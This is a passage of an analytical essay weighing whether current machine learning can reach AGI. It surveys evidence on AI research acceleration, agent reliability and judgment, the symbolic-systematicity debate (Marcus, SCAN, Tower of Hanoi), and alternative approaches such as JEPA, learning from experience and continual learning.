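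There was no clear sign of this by November 2026. METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data for the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

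If AI systems can find more efficient methods, developers will need less of every other input. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up work on still better ones, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR says its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

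Developers will probably have several more years of large increases in inputs, even if growth slows around 2030. That makes this premise plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Research by AI systems could extend this period, but if those systems invent a very different way of learning, today's machine learning will have been enough only to build the systems that found its replacement.

### Work that is hard to check

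Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, that AGI needs no ability beyond the method's reach. LeCun accepts that LLMs are good at programming and mathematics, and Naam accepts that METR's chart may be correct for METR's tasks, but both doubt that success there will carry over to everything else. Critics often name reliable rule-following and lasting learning from new experience as missing abilities. They also name steady performance in ordinary work and good judgment, and better evidence on both appeared in 2026.

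METR's horizons shrink a lot as the required success rate rises. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is only a rough extrapolation, because METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure this properly. Still, an employer would rarely accept an assistant that failed one time in five.

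METR finds very similar growth trends for the 80% and 50% horizons. By early 2026, the 80% horizon was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly as long as Opus 4.5's 50% horizon had been a few months earlier. So on METR's tasks, unreliability looks more like a delay than a permanent limit.

Results on real work are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

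These figures allow a rough estimate of the horizons. In March the odds of success were 0.30 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 to 1 on the longer ones, so doubling a task's length halved the odds. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length cut them by 37%. If the same pattern held for even shorter tasks, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but the estimate suggests that agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks and only slightly better at dependably finishing short ones, which may explain why people looking at the same company can disagree so much about its progress.

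Naam's own estimate for October, adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, is also 16 minutes for OpenAI. He gives about 9 minutes for Google. Predictions from the Epoch index and METR's chart are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. METR had expected some difference, perhaps up to tenfold, because an expert who knows a project works much faster than the people METR tests. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times unexplained. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some likely reasons, most of which METR had already pointed out. METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people, and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes.

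The most detailed test of judgment is by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for computing, and the open web to answer each question and write a paper. It couldn't look up the answers because neither original paper was public. The researchers who wrote the originals then reviewed the results.

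The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers but abandoned them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with hours left and over half of the model budget unspent, although their own papers did not meet their standards. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, failed in nearly all the same ways.

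Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has since released stronger models. But harsh reviewing doesn't seem to explain the failures, because almost anyone would count running out of ideas with half the money left as a failure.

METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An earlier METR experiment let agents spend up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best agents achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, so the agents were competitive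 only on small budgets.

None of this proves that machine learning can't produce judgment. Reinforcement learning improves whatever the developers can score, and nobody has been able to score much open-ended research. Suppose a company wanted to train a model on 10,000 projects like those in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. The agents' model use would cost $30 million, which is affordable. But if an expert needed two days to grade each paper, the grading would take 20,000 working days, or about 90 years for one person. Many useful experiments also take months to show whether they were worth doing.

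Developers could use AI graders instead. In the experiment, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. So a useful training signal may already exist, at least for spotting bad research. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats to their papers, and a company could train them to respond better. No one knows whether that would teach a model to choose good questions or only to satisfy the grader.

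Alternatively, judgment learned on checkable tasks may transfer to tasks that are hard to check. A model that has debugged thousands of programs may have learned when to give up on an approach, which would also help in a laboratory or a law firm. Results so far suggest that some judgment transfers, but too little to make agents good researchers. Readers should give AGI from current methods a high probability if they expect this transfer to improve steadily with more training, and a much lower one if they expect each kind of work to need its own training.

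### Limits that turned out not to be limits

Supporters of scaling have a good reason to distrust claims about what LLMs will never do. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun gave the example that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He thought that no text explained this, so a language model would never learn it, not even "your GPT-5000". GPT-4, released in March 2023, could easily predict that the object would move.

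LeCun underestimated how much a model can learn from indirect evidence in text, as Lenat did with common sense. LeCun's failed prediction is a reason to be less confident in any argument that a model can't learn an ability because its training data never describe it.

GPT-4's answer about the table doesn't show that LLMs understand the physical world well enough to act in it. Saying that a cup will move with a table is much easier than predicting how far it will slide, or moving a robot's hand in time to catch it. LeCun's more recent point, that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, is about how much experience a learner needs, which GPT-4's answer doesn't address.

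Failed predictions of limits are also more memorable than successful ones. People enjoy repeating the remark about GPT-5000, while a sceptic who said in 2022 that language models would still be unreliable employees in 2026 gets little credit. Optimists have also been wrong. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast from 2025, overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do by a factor of more than a hundred, although its authors had warned that real work would lag behind benchmarks.

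Machine learning's record of overcoming supposed limits is stronger evidence that it will overcome the next one than that it will overcome all of them. Suppose AGI needs ten abilities that current models lack, and each has a 90% chance of arriving with more scale and training. If the ten were independent, the chance of getting all of them would be about 35%. They probably aren't independent, because a model with good judgment would also learn other things faster, so the real chance could be a good deal higher. But if nine arrived as Amodei expects and one didn't, the last premise would still be false.

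## The argument that neural networks need explicit symbols

The oldest claim about what neural networks can't learn is that they can't apply a rule to every case it covers. The classic version is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which argues that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think others with the same parts. On this view, systematic thought needs variables and rules that work for any value of a variable, and a neural network has neither unless it merely implements a symbol system in artificial neurons. Because an AGI has to match human thought, it would need symbols.

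### Why thought looks systematic

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist, compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" from a phrase book without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. The obvious explanation is that both sentences have the same parts in different slots. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that she loves him, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts have parts and slots too.

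In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, a single node with no parts might stand for "John and Mary went to the store". Training could link that node to "John went to the store", but a list of three people would have its own node and need its own link. Such a network might draw the inference from lists of two and four people, but not from a list of three. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that an engineer could build a network without these gaps, but they objected that nothing about neural networks explained why real minds never have them.

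### Variable binding

Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of a book he first published in 2001, shows the gap with a very small test. A learner sees four examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

People say the output for 1111 should be 1111. A conventional program would use the rule "output = x". It would set x to 1111 and return x. Programmers call the first step binding the variable x to a value. This works even if the program has never received 1111 before.

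Marcus trained a small network on examples like these, and it generally answered 1110. The reason lies in gradient descent. For a connection that leaves an input node,

slope of the error for the weight = value of the input node × error signal from the next layer

The last digit was 0 in every example, so this slope was always zero and the weights from that node never changed. The weights into each output node change only in response to that node's own error, so the network learned almost nothing about the fourth digit from getting the other three right. As Marcus says, 1110 is a perfectly sound statistical inference, since the last digit had always been 0, but it isn't the inference people make.

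Extra training on the last digit didn't fix the problem. Marcus trained another network to invert all sixteen possible inputs, turning 1110 into 0001, and to copy only the inputs that ended in 0. It still couldn't copy 1111. In a similar test with words, a network that had learned "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" didn't complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

Seven-month-old babies seem to generalize in this way. Marcus and his colleagues played them two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga", then entirely new syllables. The babies looked longer towards the loudspeaker when the new syllables broke the pattern, as "wo fe fe" does.

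A neural network can follow a rule. For example, a network with one input node, one output node and a weight of 1 between them copies any number. Marcus didn't dispute this, but claimed that the usual networks, with the usual training, won't find such a rule from partial examples.

### How systematic people are

Human performance is less consistent than the sentence about John suggests. Few people can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it only nests ordinary clauses. Marcus cites an experiment in which people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two places. People corrected their aim near those places, and corrected it less the further away they pointed, much as a network might, instead of learning one correction for the whole screen.

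Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people know the rules of their language but run out of memory or attention. They point out that people do better with more time, or with pencil and paper. This is reasonable, but supporters of language models can make the same argument, because the models also make fewer mistakes when they write out their steps. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a rule is missing, in a person or in a model. The pattern of errors is better evidence. If errors increase with the length of a problem, whatever its subject, memory is probably the limit, but if they increase when someone replaces a familiar name with an odd one, the rule is probably missing.

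An AGI also needs to be only about as systematic as a competent worker, who makes mistakes and checks for them, because it has to do people's work but doesn't have to think the way they do.

### Symbols inside a network

*Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for theories of the mind based on neural networks. If they can't explain systematic thought, they fail, but if they explain it by building a symbol system out of neurons, they aren't an alternative to symbols. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) calls the dilemma potentially devastating.

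Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument may be decisive in psychology, but it matters much less for forecasting how AGI will be built. A network that learned from data to bind variables would contain the symbols they require, and it would still be a learned system. The argument supports building in symbols by hand only if training can't produce them.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that researchers had already put structured representations into networks many times. One scheme, from Paul Smolensky, binds a value to a variable by multiplication. In Marcus's example, the list (1, 1, 0) stands for John and (0, 1, 1) stands for the agent, the person who does the loving. Multiplying each number in John's list by each number in the agent's list gives a grid:

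| | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can find the agent by multiplying each row of the grid by (0, 1, 1) and adding up the results within each row. The three rows give 2, 2 and 0. Dividing by 2 gives (1, 1, 0), which stands for John. The same arithmetic would work for a name new to the network.

Smolensky designed that scheme by hand. Whether training can find something equivalent depends on the network. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* proves that some learners can't. Suppose a learner sees that AA and BB are good words and AB is a bad one, and then has to judge YY and YZ. Swapping Y and Z wherever they come second in a word doesn't change any training example, because neither letter appears in them, but it turns YY into YZ. A learner whose scores are unaffected by this kind of relabelling must therefore give both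 words the same score. The proof covers standard deep networks, but only for some ways of encoding the letters. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) also finds that the result depends on the encoding and the training procedure.

Other designs do not have this problem. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, found that convolutional networks could learn to copy and to follow rules about sequences of words, even when the test items shared no features with the training items. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about three digits also applies to the fourth.

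Transformers, the networks behind LLMs, share weights across positions too. Their attention mechanism lets each position in a text look up other positions and copy information from them. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of trained transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Given "a blicket is a", an induction head can find the first "a" and copy "blicket". The tokeniser also helps by cutting an unknown word into pieces that the model has seen. Transformers learn this copying rule in training, using an attention mechanism that people designed. So Marcus was right about the networks he tested, but his explanation of their failure would need a good deal of revision to apply to transformers.

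### From SCAN to learning how to learn

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) tested networks on rules more complicated than copying. It introduced SCAN, a set of about 21,000 commands that a network has to translate into lists of actions. For example, "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were standard before transformers.

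When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, their best network translated nearly all of them correctly. They then taught "jump" only as a one-word command, while other verbs appeared in every combination, such as "walk twice". On commands like "jump twice", accuracy was about 1%. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports 12.5% for a later recurrent network. Lake and Baroni also tested commands that needed longer lists of actions than any in training, and the best accuracy was about 21%.

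Someone who learns a new adjective, "daxy", can immediately use it in any number of sentences. Lake and Baroni suggested that networks need so much training data partly because they can't do this.

The test's design may partly explain the result. Seeing "jump" only by itself gives a network little evidence that the word works like "walk". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore tested new combinations of words that the network already knew well, such as "around right", and found that it still failed. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no pattern, so they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

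Learned systems solved most of SCAN within five years. In 2022 Google researchers gave an OpenAI language model fourteen worked examples that broke a command into shorter commands and built up the translation from those. The model scored at least 99% on every version of the test, including the one with longer outputs, where it had scored only 16% with ordinary step-by-step examples. It had some help from a small script, which expanded the Python-like shorthand it used for repeated actions, but the researchers didn't alter the model or give it a symbolic reasoner.

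Lake and Baroni themselves published a second solution in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 puzzles, each with its own miniature language in which the words had new meanings. Memorising meanings didn't help, so the network had to learn to infer a word's meaning from a few examples and then use the word in new combinations. On such puzzles, 25 people got about 81% of the answers right, the network got 82%, and GPT-4 got at most 58%. Another version of the network made errors on fewer than 1% of SCAN's "jump" commands.

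But the network got everything wrong when the answers were longer than those in training or the sentences had new structures. It had learned to put new words into familiar slots, which is most of what the sentence about John requires, but not to build larger structures from them.

### Altered sums and the Tower of Hanoi

More recent tests measure whether LLMs reason by applying rules or by relying on resemblance to problems they have seen. GSM-Symbolic (2024), a paper from Apple, took 100 school arithmetic problems and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A system that applies the rules should do equally well on every version. Several small models lost a few points when the numbers changed, but GPT-4o averaged 94.9%, compared with 95% on the original problems.

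GPT-4o's score also varied by about two points from one set of 100 problems to the next. That is no more than chance would produce. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its score on 100 of them has a standard deviation of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) = 2.2 percentage points

This part of the study was weak evidence against the best models even in 2024.

In another, more damaging part of the study, the researchers added remarks that didn't affect the answers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 32 percentage points and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17.5. But the models may have misunderstood the question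 rather than failed to bind variables. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, and children make the same sort of mistake, so a model could have assumed it was meant to subtract the five and then done the arithmetic correctly.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, n. The player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the others back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 10 need 1,023.

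With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks but never solved it with 10. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models also reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Critics quickly found problems with the study. At roughly ten tokens a move, listing the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. Some models explained the method and declined to list every move, which counted as a failure. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The models still scored zero for not solving it. Alex Lawsen, who wrote a half-joking reply with help from Claude, asked models for a program that would print the Hanoi moves, and they wrote one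 easily.

These objections explain the failures on the tallest towers and the impossible river crossings, but not the other failures. A solution for ten disks takes only about 10,000 tokens. A model that knew the method and got each move right 99.9% of the time would still complete all 1,023 moves in only 36% of attempts, so the Hanoi failures could be slips. Slips can't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves with the disks but not solve a river crossing that needed only 11. The Tower of Hanoi appears in many programming textbooks, while that version of the river puzzle is much rarer. Marcus would predict that performance depends on familiarity in this way.

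In November 2025, researchers at the technology company Cognizant used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solution took 1,048,575 moves, and the system made no errors. For each move, their software gave the model the current position and the method, had several copies of the model vote on the next move, and updated the position. The model applied the rule reliably once ordinary code kept track of the variables.

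Few results exist for the 2026 models on these exact puzzles, so the best guide is their performance on harder problems of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath would be very surprising if it couldn't keep track of what x stood for. A model that can run code can also solve a Hanoi puzzle of any reasonable size by writing about ten lines. This evidence doesn't show whether Astra could list a thousand moves unaided without a mistake, which most people couldn't do either.

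### The argument since 2024

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, make the broadest recent case for explicit symbols. They list several weaknesses of purely neural models, including poor structured reasoning, a need for huge amounts of data, unexplained answers and no guarantee that an answer obeys a rule. They cite the Apple study and earlier tests of planning. They argue that a logical solver separate from the LLM is "unavoidable" because logical reasoning depends on being able to swap one variable or symbol for another.

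That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If LLMs reason unreliably, a separate solver is one way to make them more reliable, but more training is another, and it has worked on SCAN and on mathematics. The argument about guarantees is much stronger. A network that outputs probabilities can always give some weight to a forbidden answer, whereas a solver can rule that answer out. Such a guarantee matters a great deal for an aircraft controller, but it is less clear that AGI needs one, because people can't offer such guarantees either. Belle and Marcus themselves say that combining neural networks with symbols isn't a "magic bullet" and won't be enough for general intelligence without other advances.

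Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, locates the problem in how networks learn. He argues that a network's inputs and outputs are fixed, so it can't connect to anything its designers didn't intend. He also says that training needs an objective with a slope that calculus can find, which leaves no place for hard rules. Later systems have answered much of this. An LLM's output is text, and text can be a command to any program, which is how Claude Code works. In reinforcement learning, the reward itself doesn't need a slope:

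slope of the expected reward = average of (reward × slope of the log-probability of the attempt)

Only the model's probabilities need slopes, so the reward can be a rigid rule, such as 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Sublime also argues that, for a network of fixed size, more examples eventually stop helping. The scaling formula in the previous section implies the same, but developers can build a larger model.

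Deng and Li (2025), in *How Large Language Models Need Symbolism*, make a more modest claim. They think scaling works where data are plentiful, and that people should design symbols to guide LLMs where data are scarce, as at the frontier of research. Good symbols do make thinking easier. The Pirahã people of the Amazon have no exact number words. They can match a row of objects that they can see, but become inaccurate once someone hides it. In calculus, Leibniz's notation makes the chain rule look like cancelling fractions:

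dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx

These examples show that notation is valuable, but not that people must keep supplying it by hand. An LLM learns Leibniz's notation from its training text, just as a student does from a book. It is harder to say whether a model could invent an equally good notation for a new subject, but a model that could would still be mainly learned.

### Words as symbols

Some researchers think LLMs already are symbolic systems. Chattopadhyay, Dandekar and Roy (2025), in *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that words are discrete symbols with a grammar and meanings. A word such as "apple" gets its meaning for the model from its position in the network's internal space, close to "banana" and far from "office desk". On this view, a model can learn a task without changing its weights if a judge criticises its answers in ordinary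 language and the criticisms go into the prompt.

Their experiment used 100 mathematics problems. They took training problems that a model had got wrong, added the correct solutions to its conversation, and tested it on other problems. This measures whether worked solutions help, but gives little evidence about whether the words behave as symbols inside the model.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could also easily have replied that having words doesn't make a system systematic, because the procedures that operate on the words must respond to the structure of the sentence. A phrase book, for example, is full of words but doesn't make its user systematic. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept that LLMs may handle formal symbols, such as those of logic, less naturally than words.

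Still, writing words down and rereading them helps a model. In the kiwi problem, a model can write "Sunday = 88", which binds a value to a name, and use that line three steps later. The written text serves as working memory, as it does for a person doing long division. This fits the SCAN results, where the same model's accuracy rose from 16% to 99% when the examples showed it how to write down and reuse partial answers.

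### Built in, learned or called

"AGI needs symbols" can mean that people must build a symbolic reasoner into the system, that the network must learn to manipulate symbols, or that the system must be able to call symbolic programs. Only a built-in reasoner could make the first AGI a hybrid under the working definition.

The evidence that neural networks need built-in symbols has weakened. It used to rest on failures such as copying 1111 as 1110, or failing to follow "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "walk twice". Ordinary networks have since overcome both kinds of failure through better designs, different training or better prompts. Engineers can build good hybrids, but their success doesn't prove that a purely learned system couldn't work as well.

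Learned symbols have more support. Induction heads copy tokens they have no special rule for, and Lake and Baroni's transformer learned to use new words about as well as people do. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly say these results confirm their view of what thinking requires, but if networks can learn symbols, that view gives no reason to expect a hand-built or hybrid AGI. It is still unclear how far the learned rules reach, since Lake and Baroni's network failed on every longer answer and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on the famous puzzle than on the obscure one.

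Neural networks can fill much of that gap for long, exact calculations by calling symbolic programs as tools. Belle and Marcus admit that people debate whether running Python makes a system neurosymbolic in the same way as using a dedicated logical solver. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, counts a system as neurosymbolic only if symbolic structures with well-defined meanings take a direct part in learning or inference. An agent that relies on a logical solver would probably meet that requirement. The working definition is narrower and treats both Python and logical solvers as ordinary tools.

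If neural networks do need explicit symbols, the most likely result is therefore a learned model that picks up rough symbolic skills in training and runs ordinary programs when it has to be exact. A stronger case for built-in symbols would need a task that people can do without tools and that models keep failing as they get larger, even with room to write out their steps. Tasks that involve applying unfamiliar rules over many steps are the best candidates. The test should also include people for comparison, since participants in Lake and Baroni's experiment got about a fifth of the answers wrong.

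## Learning systems of a different kind

Most well-known researchers who think LLMs won't lead to AGI don't want to replace them with hand-written symbols. Marcus does want explicit symbols, but LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes expect an AGI to learn almost everything it knows. They object to what LLMs learn from, or to the fact that LLMs stop learning after release. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also expects another change of method. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him as betting on a new architecture that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Marcus treats this as support for his own view, but the change from LSTMs to transformers only replaced one kind of neural network with another.

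### World models

Suppose a camera films a cup sliding towards the edge of a table while a tree blows about outside the window. A network that had to predict every pixel of the next frame would waste much of its capacity on the leaves, which nobody can predict. JEPA, LeCun's proposal, predicts a summary of the frame instead. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor, takes the list for the present frame, sometimes with an action such as pushing the table, and guesses the list for the next one. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

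error = distance between the predicted list and the encoder's list for the real next frame

The encoder can therefore leave out the leaves and keep the cup. But it could also produce the same list for every frame, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. LeJEPA, a version from November 2025, prevents this by penalizing the encoder unless its lists, taken over many frames, spread out in a bell curve in every direction. People design the networks and the penalty, while the training signal is what happens next in the video.

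To act, the system tries many possible actions in its predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 did this in 2025, after training on over a million hours of internet video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in laboratories not in its training data, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. That is a good result for so little robot data, but the task is very short.

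LeCun and two colleagues have since proved that LeJEPA can recover the real variables behind what a camera records, such as an object's position and speed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that the guarantee requires those variables to follow a bell curve and the data to cover the possible situations roughly evenly. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, even coverage let the system recover the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This is a problem for a JEPA meant to learn on the job, because a system pursuing goals collects this kind of uneven data. In a second preprint, the same group found current JEPA models brittle.

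LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in early 2026, when it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the project starts with fundamental research and won't produce a quick product. Most recently, in October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero said that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. Even if they are right, a better picture of the world is only one part of general ability, and no JEPA system has come close to the range of work that LLM agents already do.

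### Learning from an agent's own experience

Sutton objects that LLMs learn from what people have written instead of from the results of their own actions. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, proposed an alternative in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Their agent would learn from one long stream of observations, actions and rewards, with the rewards based mostly on measurements of the world. A health assistant, for example, might receive a reward when its user's sleep and resting heart rate improve. People would design the learning algorithm and help choose the goals, and the agent would learn the rest.

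The standard way to learn from such a stream is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each situation, and corrects it at every step:

new value = old value + step size × (reward + value of the next situation − old value)

Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and expects 10 more kilograms of tomatoes this season. It opens a vent and picks nothing that day, but the plants look better, so it now expects 14 more. The error is 0 + 14 − 10 = 4, so with a step size of 0.1 it raises its estimate for the earlier situation to 10.4. It has learned something about vents months before the season ends. This example leaves out the discount that the formula usually applies to later rewards.

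Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents of this kind. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to keep changing. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make a similar argument about reinforcement learning in general. They say a deployed agent that can't be perfect but still receives a reward signal should keep learning from that signal.

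Standard deep learning copes badly with learning a long series of tasks. In 2024 Sutton and his colleagues trained a network on thousands of image-sorting tasks, one after another. Its accuracy on each new task fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th, because the network was gradually losing its ability to learn. They prevented the decline with continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few of the least useful units to random weights. Sutton now says the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new training, "totally curable". That would be a much bigger result than the 2024 experiment, which mainly showed that a network can stay able to learn new things, not that it can remember old ones.

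AlphaZero is still the most persuasive example of learning from experience, but it practised in a perfect simulation. The AI companies' reinforcement learning similarly relies on practice environments that can be copied. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, points out that a thousand copies of an agent can practise on identical copies of a software project, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. He thinks this is one reason why models have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites. An agent that learned well from a single stream of experience would avoid the problem, but so far nobody has demonstrated one that can do a wide range of jobs. Silver has left Google DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

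### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes bases his forecast on the human brain. The design he described in *My AGI Threat Model* has a world-model that predicts what will happen, a value function that rates how good things are, and a planner that looks for actions leading to highly rated results. All of these start from random weights and keep learning as long as the system runs. The world-model learns from its prediction errors, and the value function learns from rewards by something like the formula above. People write the program that gives the rewards. In the brain, the equivalent circuits respond to pain, tasty food and probably hundreds of other things.

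The value function in this design rates ideas as well as physical situations. If the system values a better microscope and the planner finds that building one first requires a smaller laser, the value function has to start rating smaller lasers highly too. Byrnes thinks this can't work with fixed weights, because the system will keep encountering ideas that didn't exist when its training began.

Byrnes describes the design as a natural extension of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned its own model of chess, Go and dozens of video games without being given the rules. MuZero is evidence that the parts can work together in games, but nobody has built a brain-like system that does general work. For general intelligence, Byrnes relies on the brain as evidence. If human intelligence works roughly this way, the route must be possible. But neuroscientists don't agree that it does, and even a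 correct outline of the brain could leave out the details that let people learn so quickly.

### Learning on the job

All three proposals try to fix the same apparent weakness in LLMs. People learn a job from a modest amount of experience and remember what they learned. A deployed LLM's weights don't normally change, so it later loses whatever it works out unless somebody saves it. The critics conclude that AGI needs a new method.

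This combines two complaints, one about continual learning (whether a system keeps improving after deployment) and one about sample efficiency (how many examples it needs). A system could be good at one and not the other. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined an agent that learned continually but a hundred times more slowly than a person. A colleague would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, so nobody would employ it.

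People learn language from far less text than LLMs do. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour and so takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. LeCun's figure for a typical LLM is 30 trillion, which is 150,000 times as many. But people also have a great deal of other experience to help them learn language, and a brain that evolution had already shaped. If what a child sees and touches also counts as data, people don't learn from little data.

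Simply continuing to train a deployed model leads to catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many different things, so changing them to fit a new fact can damage an old skill. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that researchers first observed this over 35 years ago. The brain appears to avoid it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus and changing the rest of the cortex slowly.

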